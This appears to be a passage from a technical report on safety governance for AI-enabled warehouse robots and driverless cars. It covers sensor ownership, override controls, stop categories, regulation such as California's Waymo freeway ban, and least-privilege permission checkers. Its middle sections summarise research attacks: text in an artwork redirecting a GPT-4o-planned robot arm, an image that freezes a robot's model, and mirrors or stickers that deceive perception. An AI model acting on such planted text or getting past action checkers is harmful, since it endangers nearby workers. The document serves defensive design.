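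The owner also needs a deputy. Someone who works 40 hours a week is absent for 128 of the week's 168 hours, and the robot may be working for much of that time. The deputy needs the same authority as the owner and needs to be able to use it without phoning the owner first.

People change jobs, and industrial equipment can stay in service for more than twenty years, so a sensor may have many owners. The operator therefore needs a handover rule. The outgoing owner could give the successor a list of open faults and overdue calibrations, and keep the role until the successor signs for it. If the owner leaves suddenly, the site manager takes over automatically.

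Disabling a sensor must not make the robot more dangerous. If the floor safety manager switches off the lidar, the robot should stop and stay stopped until somebody has tested the repaired or replaced lidar.

### Dividing the work between companies

The IEC 62443 standards divide responsibility among four parties. A guide from the German technical publisher VDE Verlag describes them as a product supplier that develops and supports the components, an integrator that designs and deploys the system, a maintenance provider, and an asset owner that operates the system. For the lidar, the supplier fixes firmware flaws, the integrator chooses where to mount it, and the maintenance provider cleans and calibrates it. One company may fill several roles.

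IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), the part of the series written for asset owners, makes the asset owner "ultimately accountable" for secure operation, even when other companies do much of the work. It counts the operator as an asset owner, so the warehouse company can't transfer that accountability to its maintenance contractor. Internet connections complicate this division of responsibility because they can move functions from one company's equipment to another's. IEC (2025) has published a separate specification on how the roles apply to connected equipment.

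Each sensor needs a named person as its owner, not just a company, because an alarm at 3 a.m. has to reach a person. A second VDE Verlag guide lists chains of responsibility, escalation processes and staff qualifications among the measures an organisation has to develop. The operator can't check everything it is accountable for. It can measure the lidar's accuracy but probably can't examine the firmware, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to report flaws to the sensor's named owner.

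### A sensor register

A sensor register records these decisions. The warehouse robot's register might look like this:

| Field | Lidar | Front camera | Shelf camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Front of the chassis, 20 cm above the floor | Top of the robot, facing forward | Top of the robot, facing left |
| Function | Detects obstacles for the safety controller; helps the robot navigate | Shows the planner the aisle and its signs | Reads shelf labels |
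| Calibration | Weekly, against a target 1 m away; error of 5 cm at most | Monthly, with a printed pattern | Monthly, with 20 sample labels |
| Last check | 30 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Firmware | Version 4.1 | Version 2.7 | Version 2.7 |
| Who receives the data | Safety controller and motion controller | Main computer and the model supplier's cloud | Main computer and the model supplier's cloud |
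| If the data stops or freezes | Safety controller stops the robot | Robot finishes its current move and parks | Robot accepts no new pick-ups |
| Owner | Floor safety manager | Automation manager | Automation manager |
| Deputy | Night shift supervisor | Maintenance manager | Maintenance manager |

The row on lost data includes freezing because a camera that keeps sending the same image can appear to be working. The robot should therefore check that each image is new.

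The calibration limit should be based on the harm an error could cause. The safety controller's 1 m setting leaves 0.44 m to spare when the robot brakes from top speed. If the lidar scans ten times a second, the robot can travel another 15 cm before the next scan detects the obstacle. That leaves 0.29 m, so a lidar that overstates distances by 30 cm could cause a collision. A limit of 5 cm leaves some room for worn brakes and other delays.

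### How readings become false

Sensors often give false readings without an attacker. Dust covers a lens, a knock shifts a lidar's mounting, or a component wears out. Feng and colleagues add unstable power and heat to the accidental causes, and note that deliberate attacks can produce similar false data. The owner should therefore take a suspect sensor out of use before looking for the cause. The owner still needs to find the cause, because cleaning the lens will not stop somebody from aiming a laser at it.

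Reflections can deceive a lidar even when it is clean and correctly calibrated. A lidar sends out a pulse of light and times the echo:

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. The formula assumes that the light travelled in a straight line. Suppose the warehouse robot is 2 m from a polished steel door, and the light bounces off the door onto a pillar 1.5 m away from it, then returns the same way. The lidar will report an obstacle 3.5 m away, behind the door, where there may be nothing. A shiny surface can also deflect the pulse away from a real object. No echo returns, and the lidar records empty space.

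In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) produced both errors outdoors with ordinary mirrors. The false obstacles caused emergency braking in an experimental vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The tests used one family of lidar, at low speed and in clear weather. Low speed and clear conditions are normal in a warehouse, so the speed and weather limits matter less there than on a motorway, but the robot's lidar may react differently.

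Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal, such as light that imitates a lidar's echo. An attacker can also alter the scene without interfering with the sensor. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm that planned its actions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one test, the arm refused a legitimate request when a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". In another, it ignored a handwritten warning not to touch wet paint. An added filter corrected both mistakes. The tests show why ignoring all written text would be a poor defence, since the warehouse robot has to obey a genuine "aisle closed" sign. But they are only two demonstrations with an old model, so they don't measure how often current robots would make such errors.

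### Altered signs and real cars

Attacks on sensors often work better in the laboratory than on commercial products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published methods for hiding road signs from cameras with stickers and tried them on four commercial car models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, an attack that did work could succeed every time.

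One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has passed it, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose the car gets 20 independent chances to recognise a sign, and a sticker hides the sign from the camera 90% of the time. The chance of hiding it throughout is

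0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

A false sign that deceives the camera only 10% of the time would succeed with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Successive images are not really independent, so the true gap may be smaller, but memory clearly protects better against hidden signs than against false ones. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the commercial cars, so their low success rate is weak evidence about false ones. They also designed the stickers without access to the cars' software, and an attacker who buys the same car and practises on it might do better.

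An operator also cannot assume that other attacks would fail as often. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless vehicles' perception and found little real-world testing. An inspector should test altered signs on the complete warehouse robot, because testing the camera software alone would miss the effect of memory.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Sensors can also check one another. Suppose three sensors each fail to detect a person 1% of the time, independently, and the robot accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. With p = 0.01, the vote fails with probability

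3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. That is over thirty times better than a single sensor.

Real sensors share causes of failure, such as dust, darkness or a bad software update. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures hit all three at once. These shared failures occur 0.1% of the time, and each sensor fails separately 0.9% of the time. The vote now fails with probability

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012,

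or about 0.12%, four times as often. Shared causes account for about 80% of these failures, and more sensors of the same kind would not reduce that part.

Using different kinds of sensor helps more. Khan, Islam and Hasan note that cameras perform poorly in low light, while radar works in fog and rain but shows less detail. Comparing a sensor with other evidence of the robot's movement can also help. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists such cross-checks as a defence for sensors that track a machine's own motion. If the warehouse robot's wheels have turned far enough to cover 2 m but the lidar shows no movement, one of them is wrong.

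An attacker may be able to make all the sensors fail together. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded road scenes, and the perception software reported the objects as real in 342 of them (85.5%). This was a simulation, and it skipped the hardest part of the attack, which is deceiving both sensors at the same place within tens of milliseconds from outside a moving car. The result is therefore weak evidence that anyone could do this on a road, though it is good evidence that an object can be false even when the sensors agree on it.

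The right voting rule depends on whether it is worse to miss a person or to stop unnecessarily. If the robot stops whenever any one of the three sensors detects a person, it misses someone only when all three fail. With the shared failures above, that happens about 0.1% of the time, only slightly less often than with the two-of-three vote. If each sensor also raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently, the robot stops unnecessarily about 3% of the time. An attacker could also cause a false stop by deceiving just one sensor. These stops are usually acceptable in a warehouse because a stopped robot is rarely dangerous, whereas a car that brakes suddenly in fast traffic may cause a crash. The operator should never let two cameras outvote the warehouse robot's lidar when the lidar detects someone in the aisle.

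### People in front of the cameras

The robot's cameras also record workers and visitors, who can't easily avoid them. A server flaw can expose these images, as happened with the Romo vacuums' cameras. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose different levels of protection for different places. In shared spaces such as office corridors, a robot would mask faces before its AI processes the images, but keep the depth measurements it needs to avoid obstacles.

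Movement logs can reveal private information even when faces are masked in the images. Fan and colleagues point out that a home robot's logs could reveal that someone has Parkinson's disease, because the robot keeps fetching medication for tremors. In a warehouse, records of when the robot waits for a particular packer could reveal how often that person takes a break. The automation manager therefore has to limit who sees the logs and images, and how long the operator keeps them.

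Stronger masking can also make a robot worse at its job. Fan and colleagues argue that mild masking often reduces performance only slightly, while heavy masking can remove landmarks and cause a sudden drop. Their case studies are preliminary, so an operator should test its own settings. The warehouse robot's safety controller relies on the lidar, which measures distances and doesn't photograph faces, so the operator can mask the images sent to the cloud without weakening the emergency stop.

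### The right to the robot's data

A sensor's owner can't check its accuracy without its data, which the manufacturer may hold. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to that data. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the user can be a company that owns, rents or leases the product. A "data holder", often the manufacturer, must give the user the readily available data free of charge, at the same quality it has itself, and continuously where relevant and feasible. The user can also have the data sent to a third party, such as an independent inspector.

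Before the sale, the seller must describe what data the product can generate, roughly how much, where it can store the data and how the user can get it. The operator can copy much of this into the sensor register. The manufacturer also needs a contract with the operator before it can use the robot's non-personal data for its own purposes, so the operator can negotiate limits on that use.

The right has several limits:

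- It doesn't cover data that the product was not designed to store or transmit outside the component that produced it. If the lidar discards its raw scans, the Act doesn't oblige the manufacturer to start saving them.
- The parties can restrict access by contract if it could undermine the product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. A data holder that refuses access on these grounds must notify the authorities.
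- A data holder can demand confidentiality for trade secrets, and in exceptional cases refuse to disclose them.
- The operator can receive other people's personal data only if it has a valid legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Buying the robot doesn't give it a right to every image of its workers.

These rules may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission package that would amend both the Data Act and the GDPR. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes that position as protecting trade secrets and weakening data protection. It must still be negotiated with the European Parliament, so an operator buying a robot now should write the access it needs into the contract. The contract should also specify which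 raw sensor data the robot will save, since the Data Act doesn't require the manufacturer to save any.

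## Who may stop or override the machine?

Like a sensor, every override control needs an owner and a deputy. It also needs a rule about who may use it, because the person who has to stop a robot in a hurry may be a visitor who has never met the owner. A moving machine can have six kinds of override:

- **Local emergency stop:** someone near the machine presses a button or pulls a cord.
- **Protective stop:** the safety controller stops the machine automatically, for example when the lidar detects a person within 1 m.
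- **Remote stop:** someone elsewhere sends a stop command over a network.
- **Remote guidance:** someone elsewhere gives the machine advice or a new goal, while the machine still controls its own movements.
- **Takeover:** a person steers and brakes the machine directly, either on the spot or from a distance.
- **Withdrawal of authority:** the operator, the manufacturer or a regulator ends the machine's permission to work, everywhere or only in certain places.

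The emergency stop and the protective stop should not depend on each other. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a company safety rule, requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. A dirty lidar can then disable one without disabling the other. Neither stop should rely on the AI model. The Robot Report describes an attack called FreezeVLA, in which a single altered image froze a robot's decision-making so that it no longer responded to instructions. If the stop button worked by sending the model an instruction, that image would disable the button.

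### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robot arms:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop, then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

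A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL repeats the standard's rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function in every mode. Category 2 doesn't qualify because it leaves the motors powered, so a software fault could set them moving again.

Category 0 is the simplest, but Control Design's *Emergency Stop* warns that an emergency stop should not create a new hazard, such as upsetting a load. The warehouse robot has spring-loaded brakes that electric power holds open, so cutting the power applies them. That works well unless the load falls off. Braking tips a load forward if

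a × h > g × b

where a is the braking rate, h is the height of the load's centre of mass above the robot's deck, g is 9.8 m/s² and b is half the load's depth in the direction of travel. At the robot's 2 m/s², an evenly packed stack 40 cm deep starts to tip when its centre of mass is 0.98 m up, which means a stack about 2 m tall. A height limit of 1.5 m would leave some margin.

Other machines need power to stop safely. When power is cut, a hoist without a spring-loaded brake drops its load, and an electromagnetic gripper lets go of whatever it is holding. A machine without brakes coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of its path until it comes to rest. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so if a Unitree G1 loses power, it may fall on the person beside it. It would be safer for the robot to kneel before its power is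 cut, unless it is already crushing somebody's hand.

A car that loses power on a freeway may stop in a lane of moving traffic. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's April 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, instead uses a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Pulling over is often a good way to reach that condition, but it was the wrong choice for the taxi in San Francisco that had a pedestrian underneath.

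### Approved exit states

The right way to stop a machine therefore depends on what it is doing. In the article *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation engineers should decide in advance how a robot ends each action if it loses permission to continue. These endings are called approved exit states. Some plants already have partial versions, such as valves that move to a set position when they lose power, or the machine states in the PackML and ISA-88 automation standards. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check whether these cover every case.

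Losing permission is different from a fault or a hazard. Suppose the site manager discovers that an intruder used a stolen login to send the warehouse robot to the loading dock. The robot works perfectly and the aisle is clear, so nothing triggers the safety controller, but nobody authorised the trip. Since nobody is in immediate danger, the robot can end it in an orderly way:

| What the robot is doing | Approved exit state |
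|---|---|
| Driving along an aisle | Slow down and stop at the side |
| Passing a fire exit | Continue slowly until the exit is clear, then stop |
| Moving a box onto a packing station | Finish the transfer, then stop |
| Charging | Stay on the charger |

An emergency stop or protective stop takes precedence over all of these. The robot should also store its exit states on board, because an intruder may control the planner that would otherwise choose one.

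Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds, and stopping is dangerous only during the 2 seconds when a box is half on the packing station. Each random test has a 1 in 30 chance of landing in that period. After 20 tests, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − (29/30)²⁰ ≈ 49%,

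and after 100 tests it is about 97%. An inspector who already knows about those 2 seconds can test them directly, but random tests may reveal dangerous moments that nobody anticipated.

### Easy to stop, hard to start

An emergency stop has to work at once for anyone in danger. At top speed, the warehouse robot needs 0.56 m to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. A remote stop with a 0.5-second delay adds 0.75 m, for a total of about 1.3 m. With an on-board stop and a 0.1-second delay, the robot stops in about 0.7 m. If a person is standing 1 m ahead, the robot stops almost 30 cm short of them with the on-board stop, but hits them at about 1.1 m/s with the remote stop.

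That assumes the remote supervisor sends the command immediately. If the supervisor takes a second to notice the danger on a screen, the robot travels another 1.5 m. A password on the local button would be worse, because the robot would travel 4.5 m if typing it took three seconds.

For commands that start, steer or disable robots, keeping strangers out matters more than speed. Delaying a restart by a minute only holds up one robot's work, but a stranger who restarts a robot while a technician is reaching under it may sever the technician's finger. Leaving remote commands open is more dangerous because a stranger could send them from anywhere to the whole fleet.

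The operator can decide who gets access to each command by comparing the harm from delaying it with the harm from letting a stranger use it. For most machines, this means anyone nearby can stop the machine without logging in, while remote commands and restarting require strict authentication.

Machine safety standards already separate stopping from restarting. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), a summary of the European version of the emergency-stop standard, releasing the button must be a deliberate act and must not start the machine automatically.

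Letting anyone stop a robot invites nuisance stops. Suppose someone needlessly stops each of the warehouse's 40 robots once a day, and each restart takes three minutes. If the robots work 16 hours a day, the operator loses 2 robot-hours out of 640, or about 0.3%. A shroud around the button prevents accidental presses, and a supervisor can speak to anyone who keeps pressing it for fun. The greater danger is that staff get used to false stops and restart robots without checking the aisle.

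The rule suits a driverless taxi less well. A stop button on the outside would let a stranger trap a passenger at night, so the harm from misuse can exceed the harm from a short delay. A button inside for passengers and a separate override for emergency services make more sense.

Mass remote stops are harder to prevent, because a stolen login passes the authentication check. An intruder with a stolen support login might stop all 40 robots, or every robot of that model at every customer's site. The operator can limit the damage by letting each remote login stop only one robot at a time and requiring a second person at the warehouse to confirm anything larger. But a bad software update could make all 40 robots dangerous at once, and waiting for a second person would then be a mistake, so the warehouse also needs a fleet-stop button in a locked control room, where staff on duty can press it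 without logging in. The manufacturer can phone them if it discovers a problem.

The Robot Report recommends containing the affected part of a system where possible, without needlessly stopping the whole fleet. Wireless stop buttons send a constant signal, and the robots stop if they lose it. A radio jammer could therefore stop every robot in range, and authentication can't prevent that. The operator has to accept this risk, because a stop button that jamming could disable would be worse.

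### An override table for the warehouse robot

A visitor may not be carrying a wireless stop button, so the robot also needs a red button on its body. The full set of controls might look like this:

| Control | Who may use it | Owner | Deputy | If the link or signal fails | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Anyone | Floor safety manager | Night shift supervisor | Robot stops | Daily |
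| Wireless stop button | Anyone carrying one | Floor safety manager | Night shift supervisor | Robot stops | Daily |
| Protective stop | Automatic | Floor safety manager | Night shift supervisor | Robot stops | Weekly |
| Fleet stop | Staff in the control room | Floor safety manager | Night shift supervisor | Alarm sounds; staff use the local buttons | Monthly |
| Remote stop | Logged-in support technician, one robot at a time | Maintenance manager | Automation manager | Staff stop the robot locally | Monthly |
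| Remote guidance | Logged-in dispatcher | Automation manager | Maintenance manager | Robot finishes its current move and parks | Monthly |
| Takeover by wired handset | Trained technician beside the robot | Maintenance manager | Automation manager | Robot stops | Before each use |
| Restart | Trained staff who have checked around the robot | Floor safety manager | Night shift supervisor | Robot stays stopped | Monthly |
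| Withdrawal of authority | Site manager | Site manager | Floor safety manager | Staff stop the robot locally | Every three months, at random points in a task |

The owner of a control is responsible for it but does not have to be the person who uses it. For example, no one should have to find the floor safety manager before pressing an emergency stop button.

The test intervals matter because some faults stay hidden until someone needs the control. If such faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the control every T years, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is roughly

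λ × T / 2.

If a stop button develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and staff test it once a year, it has a 5% chance of being broken when someone presses it. Weekly tests reduce that to about 0.1%.

The operator is responsible for keeping up these tests, even if the manufacturer designed every control. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a US standard from September 2026 on the responsibilities of companies that use mobile robots.

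### Remote staff, police and road crews

California's rules for driverless vehicles distinguish two remote jobs. A remote assistant gives a car information, advice or a new goal when the car can't manage a situation, but doesn't drive it. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. Under the rules for testing, remote drivers need a state permit and a largely clean driving record, while assistants need an ordinary driving licence and training. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there.

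The manufacturer also has to report the average and maximum delays between the car and its remote assistant. The maximum matters more for safety. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car covers 14.5 m in half a second and 58 m in two seconds, so an assistant whose connection is usually good may still be unable to prevent a crash during a long delay.

Police and firefighters can intervene in several ways. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an electronic message from local officials. These measures help when a car is blocking a fire engine, but they are too slow to protect someone in a car's path, because a car at 25 mph covers more than 300 m in 30 seconds.

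The announcement also lists access to manual override systems as a requirement, but the testing rules' standards for an override apply only "if" the car has one. An officer at a crash therefore can't assume that every driverless car has a manual override.

Emergency-area messages raise the same access conflict as the warehouse robot's remote stop. A false message could clear driverless cars from a whole district, so the company has to verify the sender within the two minutes.

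Road crews have fewer options. The rules' open-ended definition of an emergency response official lists dispatchers, first responders and peace officers, but doesn't mention construction workers. Crews mostly rely on cones, signs and barriers, which work as an override only if the car recognises and obeys them.

### California's freeway restriction on Waymo

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car that month tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were attempting to block Interstate 280, as ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. The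 order covers testing as well as passenger service, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, but the DMV doesn't have to wait for an injury. Its rules define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating while officials investigate. The department also had evidence of a pattern. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and the new incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, but they are good evidence that the earlier corrections were insufficient.

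A fleet also needs an override that works across vehicles, as the case of three cars entering the same closure shows. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake, and stopping one car doesn't prevent the others from repeating it.

But withdrawing authority is slow. The order came six days after the Route 101 incident, which is reasonable for correcting a pattern but too late to protect a worker standing in the closure. A withdrawal can also be limited to certain roads. Waymo's service continued on city streets, and the company chose to pause freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas. California can go further. Cruise, another driverless car company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator,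 according to the California State Assembly.

To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The strict rule for restarting a warehouse robot likewise requires whoever asks to restart it to show that the danger has gone. An order that withdraws permission also needs to specify how a machine already in operation should stop safely. A car that is on a freeway when its permission ends should leave at the next exit instead of stopping in its lane.

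### Britain's division of responsibility

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility to named roles, which a minister's *Written statement to Parliament* explains:

- The **authorised self-driving entity** takes on legal responsibilities when the vehicle is driving itself.
- The **user-in-charge** is a person inside the vehicle, if its self-driving feature requires one. This person is the driver while the feature is off, but isn't responsible for how the vehicle drives while it is on.
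- The **no-user-in-charge operator** is a licensed organisation that runs journeys without such a person.

The government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and the Act includes an urgent procedure for suspending it. That gives Britain an override similar to the one California used against Waymo.

These roles establish in advance who is responsible for the driving, but many details are unfinished. The Act lets ministers set the licensed operator's duties by regulation. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on operator licensing, among other subjects. That stage ended in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport closes consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework*. A second consultation, on the safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise,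 closed in September. The draft principles include cyber resilience, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

Responsibility is hardest to divide when control passes from the car to a person. The car issues a transition demand, which gives the user-in-charge a limited time to take over. Someone who has been reading for an hour has to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. If that takes 10 seconds at 65 mph, the car must drive itself safely for another 290 m. It must also be able to stop by itself, in case the person has fallen asleep.

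### What human supervisors can manage

Human oversight is still necessary because automatic stops cover only dangers that engineers anticipated. The researcher Alexander Robey argues in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots, but AI-enabled ones deal with too many kinds of input for this to work alone. For example, a safety controller would ignore a pallet in front of a fire exit, but a supervisor might notice it.

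But a supervisor can watch only so much. Suppose one remote assistant is responsible for 20 driverless cars, each of which asks for help every two hours on average, and each request takes three minutes. The assistant is busy

20 × 3 / 120 = 50%

of the time. If the requests are independent, about half will arrive while the assistant is helping another car. A second assistant reduces that share to roughly 10%, counting only the requests that arrive when both are busy. Neither figure holds if a road closure causes all 20 cars to ask at once. California requires companies that test driverless cars to explain how they decide how many assistants should be available, and they should plan for that worst case as well as the average.

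People who watch a screen for hours without incident tend to miss the rare event they are there to catch. California's testing rules require companies to assess fatigue among remote drivers, but the section on remote assistants has no such requirement, even though assistants may spend just as long at a screen.

Bengio and colleagues list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing AI agents. A warehouse needs both, because a stop button doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. Bengio and colleagues also warn that when leading AI developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. This concern may also apply to a warehouse that uses another AI to watch the robots' cameras and alert staff, but the warehouse can at least test whether its monitor works. Once a week, at a random time, staff could put an empty pallet in front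 of the fire exit and measure how long it takes for someone to get an alert and move it.

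## How does least privilege apply to a machine that acts?

The override controls determine which people may stop, steer or restart the warehouse robot. But programs send it far more commands than people do, and each program needs limits too.

The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advised giving every program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from mistakes and break-ins, though it doesn't prevent them. It also shortens investigations. If only two programs can change a setting, investigators have only those two to examine.

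Least privilege works only if the system checks every request, a rule that Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. A single unchecked route lets a program ignore its limits. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the program's authority may have changed since.

The system should by default refuse any action that nobody has allowed. Engineers will forget some cases in any large system. With this default, a forgotten permission holds up a legitimate job and somebody soon complains, whereas in a system that allows whatever nobody has forbidden, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until an intruder uses it.

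### Limits on physical effect

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about shared computers, where a program either has permission to write to a file or doesn't. On a robot, the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on its magnitude and the robot's location. Permission to "drive forward" therefore needs limits on speed, force, area and time.

Suppose the loaded warehouse robot weighs 200 kg. Its energy in a collision is ½mv², which is 225 joules at its top speed of 1.5 m/s but only 25 joules at 0.5 m/s. The operator can work out a speed limit for each area from the distance at which someone might appear. The robot covers v × t before the brakes engage and v² / 2a afterwards, and the total must not exceed the clear distance d:

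v × t + v² / 2a ≤ d

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

Beside the packing stations, someone may step out 0.3 m ahead of the machine. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 0.91 m/s, so the operator sets a limit of 0.9 m/s there and keeps 1.5 m/s for the open aisles.

Besides a speed limit, a robot needs a cap on current in its motor electronics to limit force. Even at 0.1 m/s, it can crush somebody against a shelf if its motors keep pushing. An area limit keeps the robot away from stairs, fire exits and closed aisles. A time limit ends each permission to move after a few minutes, so a command that arrives late or that an intruder has copied no longer works.

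These limits protect nobody if the program they restrict can change them. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that determining whether someone can access a file also requires checking whether that person can change the permissions, and whether they can change who may change them. On the robot, this chain often leads to software updates. A support technician who isn't allowed to change the stopping distance can still do so if they can install new software on the safety controller.

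### A permission table for the warehouse robot

| | Read camera | Propose task | Command motion | Change limits | Update software | Erase logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | Yes, with faces masked | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Motion controller** | No | No | Yes, within the limits | No | No | No |
| **Safety controller** | No | No | Only to slow or stop | No | No | No |
| **Site operator** | Automation manager, to investigate a fault | Dispatcher | Trained technician with the wired handset | Floor safety manager and a second person, at the robot | Maintenance manager approves each release | No |
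| **Manufacturer support** | During an approved session | No | Only to stop one robot | No | No | No |
| **Update service** | No | No | No | No | Delivers signed files to a parked robot | No |

Two-thirds of the 36 boxes contain "No". The planner can suggest work but can't turn the wheels. That is left to the motion controller, which doesn't choose the work. The safety controller can't start the robot, so a fault in it is more likely to stop work than to cause a collision.

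An update needs both the manufacturer's signature and the maintenance manager's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of two-key arrangement because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to defeat the protection. The manager probably can't judge the code, but can refuse an unannounced update or try an update on one robot before installing it on the other 39. The safety controller should accept software updates only by cable, with someone standing at the robot.

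Nobody can erase logs, but a separate log server deletes old camera footage and movement records on a fixed schedule to protect privacy.

### One request allowed, another refused

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the AI model as an untrusted component, so that the system's security does not depend on the model behaving well. It says a separate checker should examine each action before it happens. The paper's main reason is that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past defences built into models.

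The checker should apply fixed rules and not be a second AI model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a checker denies 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If the errors are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one request through.

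On the warehouse robot, the checker is a small program on its own processor, which the planner can send requests to but can't modify. It makes five checks:

1. The request carries the planner's valid digital signature.
2. The action is in the planner's row of the permission table.
3. The route and destination are inside the allowed area.
4. The load, speed and force are within the limits.
5. The warehouse order system has a matching order, and the request has not expired.

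Suppose the planner asks the robot to carry a box from shelf C14 to packing station 3. The signature is valid, and the planner is allowed to propose tasks. Both places are on the map and the aisle is open. The stack is 1.1 m high, below the 1.5 m limit that keeps it from tipping, and a customer has ordered the box. The checker issues a permit that covers this route for three minutes, with a speed limit of 1.5 m/s in the aisle and 0.9 m/s beside the station. The motion controller then works out the wheel speeds. If staff close the aisle halfway through, the checker withdraws the permit and the robot slows and stops at the side.

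Next, the planner instructs the robot to leave a pallet at point E2 while it fetches something else. The signature is valid and this type of action is allowed, but E2 is in front of the fire exit, in an area the floor safety manager has marked as one where robots may pass but not park or unload. The checker rejects the instruction, records the rejection and alerts the dispatcher, and the pallet stays where it is. The checker would respond the same way whether the planner had made a mistake or somebody had tampered with the planner's instructions.

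The safety controller would have allowed this. The checker catches it only because a person marked the exit on the map. If the warehouse opens a temporary exit and nobody updates the map, the checker will approve placing a pallet in front of it. More generally, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy expresses what people wanted.

### Permissions in ROS 2

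Many robots already contain software that helps enforce least privilege. ROS 2 is a widely used open-source framework in which a robot's programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named channels called topics. One node might publish camera images on a topic that another subscribes to. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), an overview of the framework, describes how ROS 2 uses digital signatures to establish each participant's identity, access control to restrict what each participant may do, and encryption to stop outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones.

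The robot's owner runs a certificate authority, which signs an identity certificate for each participant. It also signs a permission file listing the topics the participant may publish or subscribe to. A participant without a valid file can't join. On the warehouse robot, the file for the planner's software would allow it to publish on the "proposed task" topic but not on "wheel speed".

ROS 2 sends messages unencrypted unless the owner switches these functions on. Its permissions control which topics a node can use, but not the values inside the messages. A node allowed to publish wheel speeds can publish any wheel speed, so the permissions can't replace the checker or the limits in the motor electronics.

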